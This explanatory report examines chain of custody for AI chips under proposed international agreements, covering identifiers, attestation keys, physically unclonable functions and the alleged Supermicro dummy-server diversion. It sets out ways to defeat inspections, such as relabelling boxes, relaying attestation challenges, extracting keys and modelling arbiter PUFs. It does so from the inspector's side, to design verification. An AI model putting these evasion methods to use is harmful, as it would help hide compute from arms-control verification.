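# Chain of custody and tamper-evident tracking for AI chips in transit and storage

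## What an inspector must be able to say about a chip that has been moved

A chain of custody is the documented and protected sequence of holders and places an item passes through between two points. Police keep one for evidence, and nuclear inspectors keep one for fuel. The idea also comes up for AI chips, the processors specialised for training or running AI models, whenever someone proposes that states count them and limit their use. A declared chip is one that a state has reported to the body that verifies such an agreement. When a declared chip is moved by lorry, the inspector at the destination wants to know that the chip unloaded is the one that was loaded. The host is the state or company that holds the chips and whose declarations the inspector is checking.

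No agreement of this kind is in force. As of November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues were still exploring what the United States and China could verify about each other (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). But chips missing from their documented locations are already a problem, because the United States restricts their export. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In one prosecution, the US Justice Department alleges that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers in place of real ones already sent to China (Fortune, 2026). CFO Dive reported that there were thousands of dummies.

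Writers on AI governance use "chain of custody" in two senses. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), it is a paper trail of responsibility in which the latest holder answers for a missing chip and random audits keep holders honest. This is meant for companies, which have something to lose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a verifiable record of where each chip goes, who controls it and how they use it, and warns that the record becomes symbolic without routine checks. The paper trail is weaker between states, since the latest holder may be the state that wanted the chip to vanish. An inspector dealing with a state therefore needs the verifiable record.

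### From die to rack

The word "chip" can refer to any of several nested layers of hardware. Nvidia's H100, the reference chip in most proposals, is built around a die, a single piece of silicon with an area of 814 square millimetres and 80 billion transistors, according to Nvidia's white paper on the design. A custom board carries the die and five stacks of memory totalling 80 gigabytes. This assembly is the module, and "one H100" normally means one module. Eight modules on a shared baseboard, together with ordinary processors, drives, network cards and power supplies, make up a server. Nvidia's own version, the DGX H100, is 36 cm high, 48 cm wide and 90 cm deep, weighs 130 kg and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Servers are mounted in racks.

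Chip makers send modules and baseboards to server makers. Equipment leaving a working data centre is more likely to be whole servers, since removing the modules from every machine takes labour and risks damage. The newest hardware can move in even larger units. Converge Digest reported that Dell was shipping complete Vera Rubin NVL72 racks to the cloud company CoreWeave. Each rack holds 72 AI processors, but NVIDIA counts 1,296 chips because it includes the memory and supporting silicon. A register that lists "chips" without saying which components it counts could therefore be wrong by a factor of eighteen even if no one has cheated.

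The nesting matters because people check an outer layer to learn about an inner one. An inspector who counts crates learns something about the modules only if nobody has opened the servers. Tags identify an item, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container since it was closed. Both can go on any layer, and the choice of layer determines how much the inspector has to infer.

### Why an agreement would move chips

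The fullest set of transfer rules comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. To allow inspectors to verify the ban, states would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") into declared, monitored facilities. Most of the hardware would stay in place, since data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could be monitored on site by cameras and inspectors. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to larger facilities, as would chips in any building that nobody can adequately secure.

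Article V requires each state to file a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type, quantity and interconnects of the chips, plus serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". A state must give the treaty's technical body 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international, and the body must approve it before any chips leave. Inspectors may observe the transfer. If the chips cross a border, both states agree routing, custody and receipt with the body, which may also demand custody records. In an emergency, a state may move chips first and notify the body as soon as practicable, and the transfer is then checked against what the state reported.

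Broken, defective and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body has coordinated the certification of their destruction. Nobody may destroy a chip unsupervised, or salvage its parts without permission. Without these rules, a host could declare a few hundred chips broken and then repair them in secret.

Article V only outlines a custody scheme. It does not specify what a custody record must contain or how an inspector is to recognise a chip on arrival, and the identifiers are compulsory only where they exist. The register cannot make up for these omissions, because a consignment can leave and arrive between two quarterly updates.

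Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, started instead with what states declare. Baker offered the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could carry over, and said explicitly that it was not a policy suggestion. States would report every cutting-edge AI chip with a unique identifier. A data-centre chip would always be in a production facility, a data centre, a storage facility, an elimination facility (where chips are destroyed), or time-limited transit between them. Inspectors would ask to see randomly chosen chips to detect diversion, examine a sample for tampering, and attend the destruction of retired chips. Vehicles would carry cameras and satellite positioning. A minimum stay at each site would stop hosts from always claiming that the requested chip had just left.

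Baker counts at least five layers of defence against chips at secret locations and three against tampering at known ones, and tentatively judges the whole highly reliable. That judgement depends on the size of the violation. Baker's cost estimates assume that a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and modest random samples will find fraud on that scale. The MIRI draft sets its threshold at 16 H100s, so a system designed to catch Baker's violation could lose whole crates of chips that the MIRI draft would treat as an illegal cluster. Verifying that no chips are missing therefore costs much more under the MIRI draft than under Baker's scheme.

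Consolidation may also be temporary. Scher and colleagues concede that centralising chips would be unnecessary if there were another way to monitor them, but for now they consider it the only feasible option short of destroying the chips. They expect on-chip mechanisms good enough for remote monitoring to take two to five years to develop, based on 2024 estimates by Aarne and colleagues. One candidate is location verification by attestation, in which the chip issues a cryptographically signed statement of its location. Inspectors would not have to visit, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the chip's private key can fake the statement.

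This would reduce the number of lorries needed, but it would not remove the need for custody. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting old chips could take only one to two years, if somebody is already tracking them. A new chip still has to get from factory to owner with its mechanism intact.

### The example shipment

A shipment of 10,000 H100 chips in 1,250 eight-chip servers might spend three days on the road and thirty days in a warehouse before it reaches a monitored facility. It would weigh about 213 tonnes, based on the packed weight of 170 kg per server that NVIDIA (2024) lists. It would fill about 850 cubic metres, based on the packed dimensions in the datasheet for a comparable machine, Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-821GE-TNHR*. The chips would be worth a little over $310 million at the mid-2025 price in the MIRI draft, about $500,000 for sixteen. About 34 Vera Rubin racks would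 provide the same computing capacity.

Under Article V, at least 47 days pass between notice and arrival. The draft counts chips as a cluster when they are physically together, even if no one has connected them, so the warehouse must itself be a declared and monitored facility. Baker's scheme gives much the same result, because the warehouse is a storage site with its own account and only the three days on the road are transit.

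Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s would take 1.2 days to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations, so a month in a warehouse with a power supply is enough to do it about 25 times. They also give three eight-chip servers in one building as an example of a cluster that must be monitored. At one server per crate, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 crates, and three crates are 0.24 per cent of the shipment. Those 24 chips would need about sixteen months to reach the limit, while a tenth of the shipment would need under twelve days. Each generation of hardware reduces the number of chips needed, and four Rubin processors already exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

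### The claim in five premises

The inspector must be able to conclude that whatever was once verified about these chips is still true. This assurance, called continuity of knowledge, rests on five premises, each of which rules out a different way of cheating.

| Premise | Cheating it excludes | Arrival for use | Arrival for destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The chip that left was the declared one | Loading a dummy or a lesser chip and keeping the real one | Required | Required |
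| 2. The same chip arrived | Substitution on the way | Required | Required |
| 3. Nobody altered it | Disabling safeguards, adding hardware, copying keys | Required | Largely moot, unless parts are gone |
| 4. Nobody operated it on the way | Secret training or other computation in transit or storage | Required | A separate breach; destruction still works |
| 5. None is missing | Diversion of part of the load | Required | Required |

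A first trusted measurement of each item's identity, known as enrolment, has to establish premise 1 before the lorry moves. Without it, even flawless custody records would not reveal that an item was a dummy from the start. Even an honest manifest entry can be too vague. Nvidia sells the H100 both as the module described above and as a plug-in card with about 65 per cent of the module's performance, so an entry that says only "H100" does not identify which type was shipped.

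A dummy is the crudest substitute, but a host with a stock of undeclared, broken H100s could send those instead and keep the declared, working ones. Every item that arrived would be a genuine H100, and the count would be right. Only a check on individual chips would catch this, which is why premise 2 is worded "the same chip" and not "the same kind of chip".

"Altered" in premise 3 has to cover theft of the chip's secrets as well as changes to its parts. Someone can copy a chip's private key without changing the hardware, and every later attestation from that chip is then worthless.

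Baker's list covers quantity, location and integrity but not premise 4, probably because Baker was considering chips with built-in mechanisms for verifying their use. For chips without these mechanisms, premise 4 needs separate evidence, which is hard to get because a chip can run for a month and still arrive as the same chip, with the same parts, in a full crate.

The last premise is about the whole set of chips, while the other four are about each chip in it. All four could be true of 9,976 chips while another 24 are hidden elsewhere. The inspector has to check the count against the host's declaration, because if the host loads only 9,976 chips and records that number, comparing the sender's record with the receiver's (the shipper-receiver difference) will show no discrepancy. None of the five premises covers chips that the host never declared. For those, Scher and colleagues rely on sales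 records, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers.

An inspector can support the premises by guarding the chips in transit or by examining them on arrival. Evidence that nobody opened the crates supports premises 2, 3 and 4 together, because nobody could have swapped, altered or switched on the chips without opening them. But a single undetected opening would undermine all three. Examination on arrival can re-establish the chips' identity and perhaps their integrity, but it is much less promising for determining past use.

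### Arrival for use and arrival for destruction

Every premise must hold for a monitored facility because the chips will keep running there. The facility's monitoring may depend on features that someone could have tampered with in transit. It also starts on the day the chips arrive, so it doesn't cover the 33 days before.

At a place of destruction, the inspector no longer has to establish most of that, only that these are the declared chips and that all of them are there. Tampering hardly matters when a chip is about to be shredded. Using the chips on the way would still breach the training limit, but it would not make their destruction less complete. Missing parts complicate this slightly. If a module arrives without its memory, only part of the chip is destroyed, and the MIRI draft bans unauthorised salvage to cover such cases.

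The job is still hard with fewer premises, because substitution is most attractive at destruction, where the inspector has the fewest natural checks. A dummy chip in a monitored data centre is exposed once someone tries to run a computation on it, but a dummy sent to a shredder never has to run one. Failing to switch on doesn't prove that a chip is a dummy either, since broken chips are also legitimately sent for destruction.

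Baker suggests making hosts store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete, as an alternative to watching their destruction closely. That would suit a rule aimed at the moving frontier of AI development, but it fits a fixed limit of 10^24 operations rather poorly, because an old H100 that still runs is as fast as it ever was. Scher and colleagues also note that the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year.

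An inspector also has to confirm a chip's identity before it is destroyed, because no one can examine it again afterward. In a monitored facility, an inspector who has doubts about a chip can come back next month and look again.

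## Serial numbers, labels and stored keys as proof of identity

Premise 1 (the declared chip left) and premise 2 (the same chip arrived) both depend on identity. For custody, "the same chip" means the same physical object that a trusted person examined at enrolment. Inspectors can't see an object's past by looking at it, so they rely on identifiers, which can help them answer three separate questions. The first is what type of object it is, such as an H100 module, the slower plug-in card, or a metal box of the right size. The second is which individual chip it is, out of all the H100s that Nvidia has made. The third is whether the identifier belongs to the object carrying it, a property called binding. If someone moves the sticker from a real H100 to a dummy, an inspector who reads the sticker gets the right type and a valid serial number, but for a chip that is somewhere else.

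### Labels and the Supermicro case

Box labels are the easiest identifiers to read. At half a minute per crate, one inspector with a barcode scanner could check all 1,250 crates of the example shipment in about ten and a half hours without opening any of them. But labels are also the easiest identifiers to move, because they are only glued on, and the inspector has to assume that each crate contains the chips it is supposed to.

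The best evidence of how well labels withstand deliberate cheating comes from the prosecution over dummy servers, pending in a New York court. The US Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant.

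Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", posed as the final buyer of about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a logistics firm then repacked the machines in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the price used for the example shipment, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100s, although some of the servers held newer and more expensive chips.

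Supermicro's compliance staff expected to find these servers in Company-1's warehouses. As orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with the dummies, non-working replicas of the servers. Scannell, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, reports the allegation that one auditor never saw the dummies in person but received photos and videos from Sun while off-site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had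 paid for.

In December 2025 the US Commerce Department came to check the servers itself. Prosecutors allege that Sun and a broker prepared some of the same dummies for the visit. The two men used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and dummies, then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

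On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (AsiaOne (2026), *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Sun made a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea establishes that Sun joined the conspiracies, but not that every detail of the indictment is true, and it proves nothing against Liaw or Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena that could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld (2026), *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang has not appeared in court.

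If the prosecutors are right, every serial number in that warehouse could have been valid, but the numbers were not reliably bound to the hardware, because the people under inspection had the building to themselves beforehand and could put any sticker on any box. The case is weaker evidence of how often this deceives inspectors, because the Department of Justice describes an attempt to pass the December inspection but does not say whether the officer believed it. It also does not say whose cameras filmed the staging or when investigators saw the footage. The timing matters because footage watched only later is more useful to a prosecutor than to an inspector.

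Checking paperwork worked no better. In 2024 an internal Supermicro review of 11 export transactions found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of any diversion. The alleged smuggling was under way at the time (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). A second internal investigation, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers had known, though the company dismissed some staff for breaking its policies.

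### From the board to the die

Each module also has a board serial number, which makers usually print on the board and store in a small on-board memory that management software can read. Moving the printed number requires opening the server, but it is still just a sticker or a line of ink. The stored copy is only as trustworthy as the memory that holds it and the software that reports it, and the host controls both. A serial number on the server's chassis is weaker evidence, because a host can remove all eight modules and leave the chassis in place.

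Chip makers also laser-mark the chip's package, usually with a part number and a production code and sometimes with a code unique to the unit. Laser marks can't be peeled off, but counterfeiters of ordinary electronic parts grind them away and apply new ones. In an H100 server the package sits under a heat sink, so reading all 10,000 marks would mean removing the cooling from every module, which risks the kind of damage the inspector is checking for.

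During manufacture, the maker can store a number in the die itself by permanently changing a pattern of tiny fuses in the silicon. Moving this number means moving the die, which is what the inspector cares about. However, any software can read the number from the chip, so a cheap microcontroller inside a dummy could output the same one. The number distinguishes real dies from one another quite well, but it does not show that the object on the bench contains a real die.

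### The challenge and the signed reply

A private key avoids the imitation problem, because a chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. Nvidia builds such a key into its recent data-centre chips, including the H100, as part of confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a customer's data to keep it from the machine's operator. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), each chip has a device identity key fused into the hardware, and Nvidia's provisioning authority signs a certificate for it. That certificate is one of five in a chain. The others cover the key that signs reports, the provisioning authority, the chip model and, at the top, Nvidia's self-signed root.

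An inspector could use the system like this:

1. At enrolment, the inspector records the chip's public device key in the register.
2. On arrival, the inspector's computer collects the certificates and checks each signature, from the device up to Nvidia's root.
3. It sends the chip a new random number, *n*.
4. When the chip started, it computed a short digital summary, *m*, of its firmware. It combined *m* with its fused secret, *s*, to derive a second key, the attestation key: *AK = f(s, m)*. It now signs a report containing *n* and *m* with the private half of that key.
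5. The inspector's computer checks the signature, confirms that *n* is the number it has just sent, and compares *m* with the list of approved firmware.
6. The inspector compares the device key with the one in the register.

The random number prevents the host from replaying an old reply. With 256 random bits, the chance of a repeat is negligible. The register has to hold the device key rather than the attestation key, because the attestation key changes whenever the firmware does. If the register held the attestation key, a routine update would make a genuine chip look like a different one.

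Ordinary customers don't need step 6. They want to verify what is running on a remote machine before they trust it with their data, and any genuine chip is enough for that. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this use. An inspector does need step 6, because stopping at step 5 would mean accepting a shipment of faulty, undeclared H100s as long as they could still sign.

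A match at step 6 shows that something with access to the key replied, but not that the key is in the object on the bench. A dummy with a hidden network link could pass the random number to the real chip in another country and return the real chip's signature. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation gives no information about where a machine is. Location verification is one way to address this, but at an inspection it is simpler to test the server in a shielded room, on equipment that the inspector has brought.

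Relying on the certificate chain also means relying on Nvidia. That suits an American inspector checking H100s in China, but a Chinese inspector in Texas would have to trust a company under the host's jurisdiction, which could in principle certify a key stored in a dummy chip. Enrolment removes part of the problem, because an inspector who has examined a chip and recorded its public key can recognise that key on arrival without Nvidia's signature. But if anyone at the factory kept a copy of the private key, recognising it is very weak evidence that the chip is the one the inspector examined.

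The dummies in the Supermicro case did not work at all, so they would have failed a test immediately. If every server in a warehouse is a dummy, testing one is enough, provided the inspector chooses it. A few dummies among real machines are much harder to find. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of three dummies among the 1,250 servers in the example shipment, an inspector would have to test about 790. If a tenth of the servers were dummies, 29 tests would be enough.

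### If someone extracts the key

A signature identifies a chip only while the private key exists nowhere else, and researchers have extracted such keys from comparable hardware. In 2018, an academic attack called Foreshadow recovered attestation keys from Intel processors using software alone. In 2025, another attack, TEE.fail, recovered them from newer Intel server processors using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Neither attack extracted a key from an Nvidia chip. Still, a host with 10,000 chips in a warehouse for thirty days has physical access and a much larger budget. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

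Anyone who has the fused secret *s* can compute *f(s, m)* for any *m*, and so can sign a report listing approved firmware whatever the chip is running. Premise 3 then fails along with premise 2. The real H100 can go to an undeclared site while a dummy with a copy of its key replies to every challenge. An inspector could expose the fraud by challenging both devices at once, but would never see the diverted one. Earlier replies also become doubtful, back to the last date when nobody could have had the key.

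If the inspector discovers that a key has been copied, revoking its certificate makes the copy useless. It also leaves the real chip, if the host still has it, without an electronic identity until someone enrols it again by other means.

The damage from a stolen key depends on which key it is. Each chip has its own key, so a host that wants to hide 24 chips this way has to extract 24 keys. An H100 in the example shipment is worth about $31,000, and extraction is attractive only if it costs less per chip than obtaining an undeclared one by other means. Theft of Nvidia's provisioning key would be far worse, because the thief could issue certificates for any number of chips that never existed. A check against the register on arrival would expose these certificates, because their keys would not be listed, unless the host had already presented them at enrolment.

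For chips that lack a secure key, Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a second processor that holds one alongside the first. This is more expensive than a sticker but has the same weakness, because a host could attach the second processor to a dummy. They also describe an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. Without this or a similar protection, the key proves only the identity of the second processor.

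### Repair and replacement

Data-centre chips fail, and their owners repair them or swap parts between them. An agreement therefore has to specify how much of a chip can change before it no longer counts as the declared chip. That depends on which part is used to identify the chip, and the best candidate is the die.

The die is a better carrier of a chip's identity than the board, because it does the arithmetic that the agreement limits and already holds the fused number and the key. If the board carried the identity, a host could take the working die from a declared board, put a dead one in its place and report a fault. The declared chip would still seem to be on the shelf with the right serial number, but its computing power would have gone elsewhere. If the die carries the identity, the same swap leaves a declared chip missing, and the inspector knows which one.

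| Part replaced | Board serial number | Fused number and device key | Result if the die carries the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server chassis | Same | Same | Same chip |
| Board | New | Same | Same chip; the register needs the new board number |
| Memory | Same | Same | Same chip; the host must account for the old memory |
| Die | Same, if the host reuses the board | New | Different chip; the host must account for the old die |

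The main weakness of this rule is that it doesn't account for memory. A die can't be used for training without memory, and a host could strip the memory from a declared chip without affecting the chip's identity. The example shipment contains 50,000 memory stacks, probably too many to register one by one. On an H100, the stacks share a package with the die, which makes them hard to remove separately, and a powered test would show whether all 80 gigabytes were still there. That seems good enough for chips going into use, but for chips going to destruction, the inspector would have to look inside the package.

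A replaced die should stay on the register as a broken chip until inspectors have watched its destruction, and the new die should enter as a new chip. The MIRI draft's rule on broken chips is already close to this, and applying it to dies would stop a host from claiming to have replaced 24 working dies and keeping them. The register also needs a convention for packages with more than one die. Nvidia's B200, one of the chips named in the Supermicro indictment, has two, and a single key for the package would not show that both were original.

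The manufacturer's repair records are of limited help. Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems, a spokesperson said in Gerut (2026), *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*. This makes smuggled servers less attractive to buy, but it also means that Nvidia's records omit any repairs made to them, which are the repairs an inspector would most want to know about.

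### Chips that cannot reply

Attestation needs a chip with power, cooling and enough working circuitry to sign. In the example shipment, the servers spend 33 days in crates without power or cooling, so they cannot sign. To run attestation mid-journey, an inspector would have to open crates and switch servers on, destroying the evidence that nobody had opened or operated them. Testing twenty DGX H100s at a time would also require a power supply for a load that could reach 204 kilowatts. In practice, attestation is therefore a test for the start and end of the journey.

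A chip may be unable to sign with its stored key when it reaches a place of destruction. Some faulty chips can probably still sign, but one with a cracked die cannot, and a host can make any chip fail. Reading the fused serial number also requires power. If a chip won't power on, the inspector has only its labels and laser marks, which are the easiest identifiers to fake, unless the inspector has already recorded a fingerprint of the chip itself, such as a physically unclonable function that can be read without power. Regular tests while chips still work would shorten the period the inspector has to account for. If a chip signed correctly in March and the host reports it broken in April, that period is one month instead of the chip's whole life.

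## Physically unclonable functions and other fingerprints of an object

A serial number or private key is information that somebody put into a chip, and somebody else could put the same information into a different object. A physically unclonable function (PUF) relies instead on unintended manufacturing differences. Two H100s built from the same design differ slightly in the widths of their wires and the switching voltages of their transistors, because no factory can control these perfectly. A PUF turns these differences into a measurement that an inspector can record and later repeat.

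The international standard *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines a physically unclonable function (PUF) as a function in a device made so that random variations in production are meant to cause differences in behaviour that are hard to reproduce physically. The standard calls the input a challenge and the output a response. *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) applied the idea to ordinary chips and set two conditions. The device must answer a challenge quickly, and an attacker who has measured the device for any feasible length of time but no longer has it must be able to predict almost nothing about its response to a randomly chosen challenge.

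Gassend and colleagues call a PUF "manufacturer resistant" if even the manufacturer can't make two identical ones. Such a PUF would avoid one risk of stored keys, because Nvidia could keep a copy of a chip's private key but could not build a second chip with the same PUF.

A PUF inside the die also stays with the die, whereas a tag glued to a box can be separated from the chip. But some PUFs are attached objects too. A resin token may be impossible to copy but easy to move to another crate, so an unclonable PUF isn't necessarily bound to the chip.

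A check has five steps:

1. At enrolment, a trusted person's equipment sends the chip a set of challenges and records the responses.
2. The inspector keeps these challenge-response pairs in a secret database.
3. At a later check, the inspector sends a challenge from the database that nobody has used since enrolment.
4. The chip responds, and the inspector counts how many bits differ from the enrolled response.
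5. If the count is at or below a threshold, the inspector accepts the chip as the same one. The inspector then deletes the pair, since an eavesdropper could replay it.

The inspector eventually uses up the challenge-response pairs in the database and has to enrol new ones. Some PUFs have only a few pairs, or just one if they take no challenge. ISO/IEC calls these "confined" and uses "extensive" for PUFs with too many pairs for an attacker to read out. Most papers still say "weak" and "strong". A weak PUF is close to a serial number that comes from the object's physical properties, and anyone who reads it once can replay it.

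### Light, delays and memory

The first PUF, from 2002, was a centimetre-wide token of clear epoxy filled with tiny glass spheres, with no electronics. A laser shining through it produced a speckled pattern, which a camera and software reduced to a 2,400-bit key. The angle and position of the laser were the challenge. The tokens cost about a penny each, and moving one sphere by less than a micron changed about half the bits, according to Scientific American.

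Repeated readings of a token after normal handling differed in about a quarter of their bits, while unrelated readings differed in half. The inventors set the threshold for a match at 41 per cent, which would wrongly reject about one genuine reading in a hundred. When they drilled a half-millimetre hole in a token, 46 per cent of the bits changed, which is above the threshold, so readings could be used to detect tampering as well as to identify the token.

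Delay-based PUFs use differences in how fast signals travel through a chip. In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a chain of stages, typically 64. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals swap paths at one stage, and a circuit at the end outputs 0 or 1 depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 stages there are 2^64 challenges, about 1.8 × 10^19, so nobody can record every response. Heat slows both paths, so comparing them cancels much of the effect.

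Memory-based PUFs usually use SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. Each cell holds its bit in a loop of two inverters. When the power comes on, the loop settles at 0 or 1, and tiny mismatches between the transistors make most cells settle the same way nearly every time. The pattern across thousands of cells is the fingerprint. Designers like SRAM PUFs because almost every chip already contains SRAM. However, an SRAM PUF takes no challenge, and the memory must lose power completely before each reading. A restart often leaves the memory powered, so the old data stays and hides the fingerprint, as Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*.

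### How close is close enough

No two readings of a chip are quite identical, so the inspector has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Let *x* be the enrolled response and *y* the later one, each *n* bits long. Their Hamming distance is the number of positions in which they differ. Suppose each bit of a genuine chip flips between readings with probability *p*, independently of the others. The distance between two readings of the same chip then follows a binomial distribution with mean *np*. Unrelated chips agree on half their bits by luck, so the distance between them has mean *n*/2. With a threshold of *t* bits, the two error rates are:

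*False-reject rate = P[Binomial(n, p) > t]*

*False-accept rate = P[Binomial(n, ½) ≤ t]*

Raising *t* makes the inspector less likely to reject a genuine chip and more likely to accept a different one.

Zeinzinger and colleagues measured realistic values of *p* on 14 boards of each of two microcontroller models. They enrolled every board at 25 °C. Later readings at that temperature differed from the enrolled ones by an average of 3.9 per cent for one model and 4.2 per cent for the other. At 50 °C the averages rose to 5.4 and 7.7 per cent, and the worst reading differed by 11.4 per cent. Readings from different boards of the same model differed by close to 50 per cent.

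For the example shipment, assume a 128-bit reading from each of the 10,000 chips and a fairly pessimistic *p* of 10 per cent. Assume also that the host has 10,000 undeclared H100s and searches them for chance lookalikes of the declared ones, which gives it 100 million pairs to try.

| Threshold | False-reject rate | Genuine chips rejected, out of 10,000 | False-accept rate | Lookalikes among 100 million pairs |
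|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 bits (15%) | 3.0% | 298 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.000000008 |
| 26 bits (20%) | 0.015% | 1.5 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0004 |
| 29 bits (23%) | 0.0008% | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 |
| 32 bits (25%) | 0.00003% | 0.003 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.6 |

At 29 bits, the inspector would probably reject no genuine chips and the host would probably find no lookalikes. Longer readings make both errors much less likely. With 256 bits and a threshold of 64, the expected number of each is below one in ten million.

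The weak point in this arithmetic is assuming that errors are independent, because a hot room affects every chip at once. If *p* rose to 15 per cent, the 26-bit threshold would reject about 400 genuine chips instead of one or two. A host could warm the chips on purpose, complain that the test is unreliable and ask for a looser threshold. The inspector should therefore control the temperature at each check, or enrol every chip at several temperatures.

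### From a noisy reading to a key

A chip can't use a noisy reading directly as a cryptographic key, because a single wrong bit makes the key useless. A fuzzy extractor solves this with an error-correcting code, which is a set of bit strings ("codewords") different enough from one another that one with a few wrong bits is still recognisable.

At enrolment, the device picks a random codeword *c* and stores *h = x ⊕ c*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Later it takes a new reading *y* and computes *y ⊕ h*, which is *c* with errors in exactly the positions where *y* differs from *x*. The code removes the errors to recover *c*, and *c ⊕ h* gives the original *x*. The device derives its key from *x*. It never has to store *x* or the key, and in a sound design *h* alone doesn't reveal enough to find either.

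The simplest code repeats each bit and takes a majority vote. If 21 memory cells carry each bit of the key, the vote is wrong only if at least 11 cells are wrong. At *p* = 10 per cent, this happens about 1.4 times in a million. A 128-bit key would then need 2,688 cells, more than practical codes need, and fewer than two of the 10,000 chips would fail to reproduce the key.

The designer must decide in advance how many errors to tolerate. Zeinzinger and colleagues built an extractor that tolerated five errors in 128 bits. It worked at 25 °C but failed at 10 °C and 50 °C. Tolerating eight errors fixed the problem, but in their unusual design it increased the stored data from 81 to 1,600 kibibytes.

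For custody, comparing the raw readings is often more informative than deriving a key, because a key either works or doesn't. A distance of 27 bits between readings, against a threshold of 26, suggests that the chip is hot or ageing, while a distance of 64 suggests a different chip.

### Forged fingerprints

The error rates above cover accidental lookalikes, not forgeries. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* distinguishes a perfect copy of a PUF, which current technology cannot build atom by atom, from a functional clone, which only gives the same responses. A functional clone is easier to make, and it would be enough to fool an inspector, who sees only the responses.

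Gassend and colleagues expected attackers to find it very hard to predict a delay-based PUF's responses. They thought a working model would need delays accurate to within 0.01 per cent, and that a general method for building such models would be a breakthrough. Two years later, three of them helped to invent the arbiter PUF, which turned out to be easy to model. A 64-stage arbiter PUF has 1.8 × 10^19 possible challenges, but each response depends on a sum of small delays, so an attacker has to learn only about 65 numbers. In 2010, Rührmair and colleagues used machine learning to predict 99 per cent of the responses of a simulated 64-stage arbiter PUF. They needed 2,555 known challenge-response pairs and a fraction of a second of computing.

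Designers responded with the XOR arbiter PUF, which sends each challenge through several chains and combines their outputs so that an attacker never sees the output of any single chain. Rührmair and colleagues still needed only 200,000 challenge-response pairs and 31 hours to model a PUF with six chains. Adding chains also adds noise, which limits how many designers can use. If each chain errs 5 per cent of the time, a combination of six errs 23 per cent of the time. This noise doesn't reliably protect the PUF. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) reports accurate models of noisy XOR PUFs when the attacker can choose the challenges.

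The other response was to limit access. Gassend and colleagues describe a "controlled" PUF, which can be queried only through a circuit that restricts the inputs anyone can send. This works well for a bank card that a thief has for an afternoon, but it is less reassuring for an AI chip, because the host may have the chip for years before and after enrolment and can attack the restricting circuit too. An inspector should assume that a state can model any delay-based PUF it can query freely.

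SRAM PUFs resist modelling because each cell is nearly independent of its neighbours, but Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) physically cloned one by altering another chip to give the same response. The experiment used a proof-of-concept PUF and required specialised laboratory equipment that a state with a semiconductor industry would have.

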